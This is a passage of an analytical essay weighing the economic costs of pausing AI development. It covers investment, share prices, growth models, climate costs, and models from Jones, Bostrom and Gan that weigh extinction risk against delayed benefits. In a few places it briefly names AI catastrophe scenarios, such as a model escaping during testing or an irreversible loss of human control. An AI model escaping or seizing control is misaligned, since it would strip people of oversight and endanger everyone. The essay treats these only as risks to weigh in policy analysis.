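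The companies could also overinvest because they are competing for the same customers and each expects to win. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required jump in productivity ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. So each company is investing as if productivity will at least double, but the total gain will be smaller if some of them fail. The 2.7-fold estimate of the productivity gain could also be too low if the AI companies have market power, because a company with a monopoly limits its investment to keep prices high.

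AI could be valuable even if companies have overinvested in it. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein calls AI investment "probably a bubble" but still expects AI to raise productivity significantly. The extra fibre-optic cables eventually came into use. American railroad companies had 254,000 miles of track in 1916 and later abandoned about 63% of it, mostly because cars and highways took their traffic. A crash in AI investment might mean only that companies built too much too soon, in which case delaying better models would still deprive users of some benefit.

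Even if the investors are right, the estimate is incomplete. It assumes that the AI companies keep all the gains and that no other industry benefits from cheaper AI. Jessica Wachter agreed that this makes the GDP figure too low, and said the paper does not answer the question of social welfare. She also said governments should not regulate AI or hold it back, but that is her opinion and does not follow from the calculation.

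### A model of share prices during a pause

In May 2026 an investor who blogs at Bayesian Investor, worried about his own shares, modelled how the stock market would respond to a pause in AI development. In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 on a two-year pause that starts in 2028. An international agency restricts large data centres, spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal pace. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, immediately drops 27.8%, losing $20 trillion in value.

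In this scenario, AI labs lose 69% of their value, chip companies 56%, and the five big data-centre owners 34%. Companies outside AI fall 12% at first but are down only 0.6% after a year, on the assumption that investors panic briefly. The whole index is still down 17.6% after a year.

He varied one assumption at a time to see how the immediate fall would change.

| Assumption | Smallest fall in the S&P 500, % | Largest fall, % |
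|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | 22.5 | 31.8 |
| How much of AI's near-term value requires new training | 22.2 | 31.2 |
| How fast computing power would grow | 24.1 | 30.8 |
| Speed of progress after the pause (75% or 30% of the unregulated speed) | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| Length of the pause (one or four years) | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| How much easy progress remains | 27.1 | 28.4 |

The length of the pause hardly affects the fall, so the fall is a poor guide to the cost of each additional year of waiting. It depends more on the assumption that regulation will slow AI after the pause, to half its unregulated speed in the main version. AI revenue in 2040 is then $26 trillion, compared with $201 trillion without a pause. A two-year delay with no slowdown afterwards would put 2040 revenue at the level otherwise reached in 2038, $101 trillion. The delay alone would therefore account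 for $100 trillion of the lost revenue in 2040, and slower progress after the pause for the other $75 trillion. Even in the mildest version, progress resumes at only 75% of its unregulated speed, so none of these results measures the cost of a delay alone.

The model also assumes that without a pause, annual economic growth would climb to 30% by 2040, and that investors would come to expect this by 2028. Its output implies that the pause would reduce the value of AI companies by $840 trillion, yet the whole S&P 500 is worth $72 trillion before the pause. Investors who expected to lose that much would have paid far more for the shares beforehand, so the 27.8% cannot follow from the revenue forecasts alone. He calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary" and asks readers to focus on how the results depend on them.

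The market's actual response to talk of a slowdown has been milder. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) reports that investors were somewhat nervous after industry leaders called for a slower pace in September, but that some thought guardrails could help the AI sector. This is weak evidence of how markets would react to a pause, since no government had imposed one.

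### Why lost share value is not lost welfare

Suppose investors expect a new AI model to earn its maker $10 billion, of which $8 billion will come from customers who leave an older software company. If a pause stops the release, the AI company loses the $10 billion but the software company keeps its $8 billion, so shareholders as a group are only $2 billion worse off. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes investors who fear that AI will deliver too much rather than too little, as one would expect if AI threatens other companies' profits.

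The transfer can also come from workers. A company that replaces $1 million of wages with $200,000 of spending on AI raises its profits by $800,000. The country is richer by about that amount if the workers find equally productive jobs, but if they never work again, most of the added profit is income they have lost.

Share prices also move when interest rates change. A company that will earn $10 a year for ever is worth about $91 at an interest rate of 11% and $143 at 7%. Bayesian Investor expects a rate of 11% in 2029 without a pause and 7% with one. At those rates, a pause would make this company's shares more valuable even though the company produced nothing extra.

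The investment that a pause prevents is not a loss in itself either. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that the resources now used for AI would not otherwise sit idle. Engineers could do other work, and companies could use their chips to run existing models. But these changes would take time, and falling share prices could do damage in the meantime. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks that high share prices have so far supported spending in the American economy more than AI investment has, because people spend more when their savings grow. A crash could therefore cause a recession, with real losses for people who own no shares. An estimate of the cost of a pause should include the risk of a recession, but it should not count the whole fall in share prices as a cost.

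All of this suggests that lost share value overstates the loss of welfare. But share prices leave out the gains to users, which could be much larger than the gains to shareholders. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the benefit went to customers, because competitors copied the innovators' ideas and prices fell.

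If AI followed the same pattern, users would lose more than forty times as much from a delay as innovators would. Applying this ratio to the $20 trillion fall in share prices would be a mistake, because Nordhaus measured only the extra profit from innovation, while share prices also include ordinary returns on buildings and equipment and profits from business taken from rivals. It would put users' losses at about $900 trillion, or thirty years of American GDP. His 2.2% is also an average, and the share can be very different for a single technology. Railroad owners' share was either 7% or 41%, depending on how inefficient markets were.

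The economist Justin Wolfers argues in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026) that investors' losses should count for little in the decision. He says that all the money invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible benefits and harms of very powerful AI could be worth quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so a loss of trillions has "too few zeros" to matter. He has not calculated those larger sums. A quintillion dollars is more than 30,000 years of American GDP, so reaching it requires extraordinary growth or counting many future generations.

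Wolfers makes a good case for ignoring investors' losses, even if the stakes are a thousand times smaller than he suggests. But he expects enormous benefits as well as risks, and a pause would delay the benefits. His argument therefore does not show whether a pause would be worthwhile.

### What bond prices add

Government bonds avoid some of these problems because their payments don't depend on which AI company wins. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who think AI may kill everyone. In simple models, both beliefs should raise long-term interest rates, because borrowers have to offer more to attract savings.

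Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. They studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Around the release dates, yields on long-term American government bonds (the interest rates buyers earn) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

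Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance), by about 0.1 percentage points. But yields could also have fallen while investors expected faster growth. AI may enrich wealthy households that save a lot and buy bonds, or faster growth may make it easier for the government to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

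The companies' spending thus suggests optimism about growth, while bond yields could reflect either optimism or pessimism. Share prices are similarly ambiguous. Yglesias writes that people who worry about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, because they expect AI to transform the economy before any catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will cure cancer and someone who thinks it will cause human extinction may both buy shares in the chip company Nvidia.

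### How AI could raise the growth rate

Investment data mainly reflect what companies hope to earn from selling AI. The cost of delay could be much larger if AI also speeds up research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) separates AI that helps make goods from AI that helps make ideas. The distinction matters because everyone can use an idea at once and later researchers can build on it.

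A simple equation for the production of ideas is

yearly growth of technology = c × R ÷ A^β

where R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 2, research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%.

Suppose AI doubles research effort once. Technology growth rises from 2% to 4% a year at first, then gradually returns to 2% as new ideas get harder to find. Technology ends up 41% above its old path (2^(1/2) is 1.41). If AI instead makes research effort grow by 10% every year, technology growth eventually reaches 5% a year and stays there for as long as research effort keeps growing at that rate.

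Growth can accelerate without limit if better technology increases research effort, by improving the chips and software that AI researchers run on and by making more money available to buy them. With β at 2, this happens if every 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by more than 2%. If it raises effort by 3%, growth that starts at 2% a year reaches 4% after 25 years and 10% after 40, and becomes infinite after 50. No real economy could grow that fast, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. If a 1% improvement raises effort by only 1%, and nobody adds human researchers, growth slowly falls toward zero.

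Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this kind of feedback in much more detail. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks people now do, so output rises and some of it is reinvested.

The model includes factors that slow this process, such as the time it takes to build factories, limits on energy, and tasks that are hard to automate. It leaves out data shortages and all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. An optional setting accounts for research that benefits people who did not pay for it, which leads to too little investment in AI. With that setting, AI arrives too slowly even without a pause, but the model does not subtract any harm AI might cause.

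### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth emphasise the tasks that AI cannot do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links because the economy, like a chain, is limited by its weakest part. In their model, every task is essential, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the 1986 destruction of the space shuttle Challenger, now a standard example of a weak link.

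For an economy with two tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives

output = 1 ÷ (1/X + 1/Y)

if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace the other, is one half. X and Y are the amounts of each task. If people do 2 units of each, output is 1. Now suppose AI does an infinite amount of the first task. Output rises only to 2. If the people who used to do the first task all move to the second, output rises to 4. After that, it grows only as fast as people get better at the second task.

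Jones and Tonetti estimated how much past growth came from automation. They found that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the American private business sector had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if the machines already in use had kept improving. This scenario resembles a permanent pause that leaves existing technology in use, and the result suggests that the gains from improving existing tools eventually run out.

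The 87% is a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when each task had been automated, and they call this a "heroic measurement". Another summary of their work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

They then simulated the future in a model where AI helps to produce both goods and ideas, and where growth explodes only once machines can do every essential task. If automation continues at the pace of the whole private business sector, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

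*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from Bayesian Investor, reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. It forecasts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will happen sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the main disagreement is over how seriously bottlenecks will hold back growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which explosive growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

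### What a lost year would cost

Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and a pause delays all the additional growth from AI by a year. Output in any later year is then lower by roughly the growth AI would have added that year without the pause. For example, if the economy would have grown by 30% in 2040, the pause reduces that year's output to 1.02 ÷ 1.30, or 78%, of what it would have been.

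| Forecast | Growth without a pause, % a year | Output lost in that year because of a one-year delay, % |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace of automation, 2075 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Jones's fastest scenario, 2040 | 13 | 10 |
| Bayesian Investor, 2040 | 30 | 22 |

The same delay can therefore produce losses for a single year that differ by a factor of more than forty. The loss also recurs every year unless the economy catches up. If the additional growth builds up steadily to half a percentage point by 2075 and then stays there, the losses from a one-year delay add up to about 16% of one year's GDP, or nearly $5 trillion, at the 2% net discount rate used earlier.

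The total cost of a delay has no finite value under explosive growth. The delay formula works only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, and an economy growing by 30% a year breaks this condition, so the total keeps rising as later years are included. Money also becomes a poor measure of welfare, since people who are a hundred times richer would hardly notice a loss that would be terrible today.

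Catch-up could reduce all these losses, especially if companies kept building data centres during a pause on training. But if the pause also deterred investors, there would be less computing power when it ended and the gap could grow.

With weak links, the cost depends on whether the pause delays the task that is holding the economy back. Suppose AI could design new drugs instantly in 2030, but patients cannot get them until robots can run the factories in 2040. If a pause delays the designs until 2031 and the robots still arrive in 2040, patients lose nothing. If the robots depend on better AI, a pause could make the drugs a year late. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links might slow the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward, because breaking a single link can damage a whole system. An AI that is very good at software could help someone hack the financial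 system long before it could double incomes. In that case, an early pause would delay few benefits and could still avoid some of the danger.

### Why past growth cannot settle it

Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that computers have become roughly 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing by about 2% a year. This fits well with the weak-links view, in which even a huge improvement in one kind of task makes little difference to the overall growth rate because people still have to do the others.

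But people who expect explosive growth can also explain this history. Computers used to carry out calculations that people chose, so better computers did not design their own successors. If AI can design its own successors, it would create a feedback loop that was absent over the past fifty years and in every earlier economy, so there is no historical record of its effects.

An explosion in growth would also not be obvious at first. In the example where growth becomes infinite after fifty years, it is only 2.5% in the tenth year. An ordinary recession or recovery changes growth by more than half a percentage point, so economists could watch for a decade without knowing which path the economy was on.

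Jones and Tonetti's results show that historical data do little to narrow forecasts of growth. They calibrated the same model to two sets of American data. With data for all private business, the model projects growth of 2.5% in 2075, and with data for the computer industry, it projects infinite income around 2060. Choosing between these projections requires knowing whether future work will be as easy to automate as past work in the computer industry. The performance of AI research agents is more direct evidence, but it is also ambiguous. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours, but according to the weak-links argument, the tasks they don't complete could still hold back growth.

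## Weighing delay against lives saved and harm avoided

A growth model can estimate how much output a pause would lose, but the decision also depends on how much harm a pause would avoid. The historical estimates mostly leave out harm. Fogel added up freight rates, inventories and canal works, which somebody had paid for. Trains also hit people, and steam engines filled towns with coal smoke, but freight rates reflect these harms only if the railroad has to pay for them.

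### Smoke, accidents and a warmer climate

Suppose a railroad saves shippers $10 million a year, while its smoke and accidents do $3 million of harm to people who never use it. The social saving is still $10 million, but the country gains only $7 million if the wagons that the trains replaced did no harm. If the wagons did $1 million of harm a year, the country gains $8 million, and a year without the railroad would cost it that amount.

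*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) estimates one such harm from AI. It adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and considers two scenarios. Without AI, annual growth in output per person slowly declines to 1.8% by 2100. Growth settles at about 2.1% if AI resembles earlier information technology, and reaches 4.1% if AI resembles a new industrial revolution. Emissions rise because data centres use a lot of energy and a richer economy produces more. With today's weak climate policies, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the first scenario and 0.8°C in the second.

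| Climate policy | Share of AI's economic gains offset by climate costs, %: AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Today's weak policies | about 20 | about 25 |
| Warming limited to 2°C | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Best carbon tax | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The offset depends more on climate policy than on AI. A good carbon tax would remove most of the harm without delaying AI, whereas a pause would give up four or five dollars of gains for each dollar of climate costs it avoided. Avoiding harms of this size would offset at most a quarter of the gross cost of delay, which isn't enough to justify a pause on its own, though avoiding a catastrophe could be.

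### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Charles Jones, one of the two economists behind the weak-links model, has studied how much human extinction risk would be worth accepting for much faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society can stop using AI at any point and keep the income it has reached. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up".

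Official American values for a life imply that one year of it is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore costs a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is equivalent to 6% of consumption, and it raises consumption by 10%. The general rule is to continue as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

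where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With a yearly risk of 1% and growth of 10%, society should stop when it reaches ten.

How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The multiple is then 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today, and it reaches ten only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years of AI, with a 33% cumulative chance of extinction.

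If risk aversion is 2, each doubling of income adds half as much as the one before. The multiple becomes 7c − 1, so it reaches ten when people are 57% richer. Society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If risk aversion is 3, it stops after about two and a half years, having accepted a 2% risk.

The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk, which is an invented number. If it is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI costs 12% of consumption and adds only 10%, so society should stop at once, even under log utility, and the acceptable risk falls from 33% to zero.

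### Longer lives count for more than money

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and an AI that makes consumption infinite. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if the only alternative is never to launch.

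| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because the well-being that consumption can provide has an upper limit. That limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, so an estimate of the cost of delay that covers only GDP may leave out the largest item.

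Jones acknowledges that it might be better to launch later if waiting would make the AI safer, so a cutoff of 29% does not mean that society should launch an AI with a 29% chance of killing everyone. His model can also be used to value a delay. Suppose a launch today carries a 2% risk, and waiting a year postpones all the benefits by exactly a year. Under log utility, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. With risk aversion of 2, a reduction of 0.16 points is enough, or 0.6 points if AI would also halve the death rate.

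These thresholds are much lower than the cutoffs in the table because a one-year delay means losing one year of benefits instead of all of them. But calculating the thresholds requires assuming how much safer a year of waiting makes AI, and nobody has measured that.

### Buying safety with money

Society could also pay for more safety research. If a life is worth $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

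His main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care only about their own lives. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was small or the money did too little to reduce it.

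In a $30 trillion economy, 8.1% of GDP is $2.4 trillion a year, which exceeds some estimates of the cost of a one-year pause. This comparison supports a pause only if time reduces the risk about as well as money does in the economic model. Time could be more effective than money, since researchers may need months to study one AI model before anyone builds the next, however much funding they have. It could also be less effective, if the dangers appear only in models that a pause would prevent anyone from building.

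### The people who die during the wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts longer lives at the centre of his argument about delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and ageing. If it kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore increases life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if

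(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

He then considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. With 40 years left on average, people have a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of delay. Those deaths count as a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5% times the chance of success. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but the expected loss from deaths during that year is also about 2 points (2.5% × 80%). The best wait is therefore about eight months.

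| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait if today's risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A delay of years can be right if the risk is high and safety research works, even on a view that gives great weight to the people who would die waiting. If AI added 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 33%, and the eight-month wait would become nearly eleven years in the same formula. The argument for haste therefore depends heavily on a cure for ageing, and on that cure reaching patients soon after the launch.

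Bostrom would also put the pause late, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before a system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns. In his scenarios, the best pause at that stage often lasts between four months and a little over a year.

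The best launch date also differs between people. An 85-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier date, since they include many of the old and sick.

### People who do not exist yet

All of these waits are based only on the lives of people alive now. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. If one had, humanity might now be extinct. Readers also pointed out that people alive now want their children to be happy and the world to go on, which a count of their own life years leaves out.

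Bostrom answered that he was exploring what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. Another reader agreed that people care little about the far future in practice, citing falling birth rates and the slow response to climate change. But people who care more about the present than about the year 3000 may still consider extinction a much greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive.

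Bostrom now describes his own 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", as showing that even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. For example, suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Removing a 1% chance of extinction would save an expected ten million of those years, so it would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

Whether to wait months or millennia depends largely on how much future people matter, which economic history cannot determine. In an intermediate case, Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, and the best amount to spend on safety rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

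Giving more weight to the future can also raise the acceptable risk, because future generations would live longer too if AI cut the death rate. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, but lowers it from 7% to 3% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. As before, these figures compare launching with never launching. Someone who values the distant future can usually get the longer lives at a lower risk by launching later.

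### When harm cannot be undone

These models treat the launch as a single event, but society can also introduce AI gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) lets each industry adopt a new technology at a different time. The technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to return to the old one. Schools, for example, might discover that language models harm learning but be unable to get students to stop using them.

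Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster, and that if it will, the disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year. After ten years without one, their estimate falls to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to use AI first in the industries where it could do the least damage, then extend it to others as confidence grows, so adoption is slow at first and accelerates later.

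Waiting can be better than adopting AI now. Suppose a school system gets $100 million of value a year from its old methods and would get $110 million with AI. If AI proves harmful, it does $165 million of damage a year, and there is a 50% chance that the schools cannot return to their old methods. Each year of use carries a 1% chance (20% × 10% × 50%) of being trapped in this way. If the value of the old methods grows by 1% a year, AI's value and damage grow by 2%, and the discount rate is 5%, being trapped would cost about $4.3 billion. The expected loss is $43 million for each year of use, more than four times the $10 million gain, so the schools should wait.

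If AI improved by 4% a year instead, its potential for damage would also grow faster, and the expected loss would rise to $80 million. This leads to Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result, that faster improvement can justify slower adoption. Faster improvement also widens the technology's lead over the old methods, which can outweigh the added risk at first, but eventually the risk of irreversible damage matters more.

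Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few industries use AI. If the harm shows up only with widespread use, people learn much less by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans raises a similar issue for non-existential risks. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the case for a pause as a case for learning about the harms during it. If nobody can learn, he sees little alternative to going ahead unless the worry is extreme.

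Slowing adoption is also different from pausing frontier development. Regulators could keep AI out of the industries where it might do the most harm while letting accountants and translators use the newest model. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend something like this where regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry. This would preserve most of the ordinary benefits, but it would offer little protection against a model that is dangerous before any industry adopts it, such as one that escapes during testing.

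### A ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this last kind of danger and the computing power needed to reduce it. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, going through this period at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

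A regulator wants to make two promises. The risk ceiling limits the danger in any month to about 5%, or 1.6% for each of three companies. The development deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. In the model,

monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

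where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge that halves the danger of today's model also halves the danger of every later one.

Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company used all its chips for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 more. Both promises can therefore be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

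Gan's solution is for the company to stop improving its models for a year, use all its chips for safety research, and then repeat the development path it would have followed, exactly a year late. Growing computing power makes this possible. Suppose the company starts with 100 chips and would normally have used 50 of them for research on better models. Its computing power doubles every six months, so a year later it has the equivalent of 400 chips. Research on better models still needs only 50, which leaves 350 for safety work.

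The company can keep that advantage as it retraces its path, because its total computing power remains four times what it would have been at the same stage without the delay. Every advance during this period still arrives 12 months late, but the company can avoid falling further behind without working any faster, and it has far more computing power left for safety.

This depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. If computing power only doubled in a year, development would need a quarter of the chips. If investors stopped building data centres, development would still need half.

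### What the lost services buy

The table compares full speed with two ways of learning first. Productivity is relative to the value Gan assumed for safety research.

| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe, % | Five-year value of services lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.00 | 75 | 0 |
| Learn for a year, then use all spare chips for safety | 0.69 | 8 | 13 |
| Same plan | 1.00 | 2 | 13 |
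| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare chips with customers | 1.00 | 8 | 4.1 |

Gan's main comparison is between an 8% risk and a 75% risk. The plan with the 8% risk deprives customers of 13% of the services they would have received over five years. The 8% applies when safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the lowest level at which both of the plan's promises hold. The 75% applies at the assumed productivity, where the same plan leaves a risk of 2%. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, so measured over two years, they lose all of the services.

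The 13% figure comes from a formula for the quality and quantity of AI services. It is not an estimate of lost welfare, and it leaves out people who would die while waiting for a medical discovery. In the model, AI also stops improving once it surpasses top human experts, so the delayed company eventually catches up. If AI kept improving, the loss could continue long after five years.

The model's inputs are judgments. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research is set to match another of the group's judgments, that regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%, though not for exactly the same catastrophe. If the risk at full speed were 10% and everything else in the model stayed the same, the year of learning would lower it to about 0.6%. Giving up the same 13%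 of services would then reduce the risk by 9 percentage points instead of 67.

Even 9 points is far more than the fraction of a point that would justify a year's wait in Jones's model. The argument for waiting can therefore hold even if the estimated risk is much lower. It is less likely to hold if safety research doesn't work. In an extreme case, where research produces no useful knowledge and a rule slows development by limiting chips, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points because people spend longer with dangerous models that are no safer than before.

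A pause followed by a sprint can have the opposite effect in the model. If the company pauses for a year at the start, learns nothing, and then uses its larger stock of chips to develop faster, the risk falls by 4.7 points because the company spends less time with the most dangerous models. Gan assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried advances are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could cancel this reduction or make the pause harmful.

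### A rival that does not slow down

The rival in Gan's model only sets a deadline. It does not react to the leader's pause or cause a catastrophe of its own, but the length of its lag matters a great deal. If the lag let the leader delay only four months instead of 12, safety research would have to be at least 78% as productive as assumed for any schedule to work, up from 57%. The plan to learn and then replay would need slightly more than the assumed productivity, so the regulator could no longer rely on it.

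A rival that continues at full speed also limits how much a delay can reduce risk. Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 19%. If both wait and each reduces its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 2%. If only one waits, the total falls to 11%. But if the company that waits loses its lead to a less careful rival with a 20% risk, the total rises to 21%, which is higher than if neither had waited.

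A pause by one company prevents less harm than a worldwide pause, and customers lose less from it. Multiplying the results of a model of a worldwide pause by the company's market share would misestimate both effects, because a rival may speed up, copy the pausing company's safety research or take more risks.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads last only a few months, so this could not provide the waits of several years in his table. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but work might then move to secret or military projects, some countries might cheat, and the enforcing authority might become too powerful or never lift the pause. He thinks that even if American and Chinese projects were level,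 both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle.
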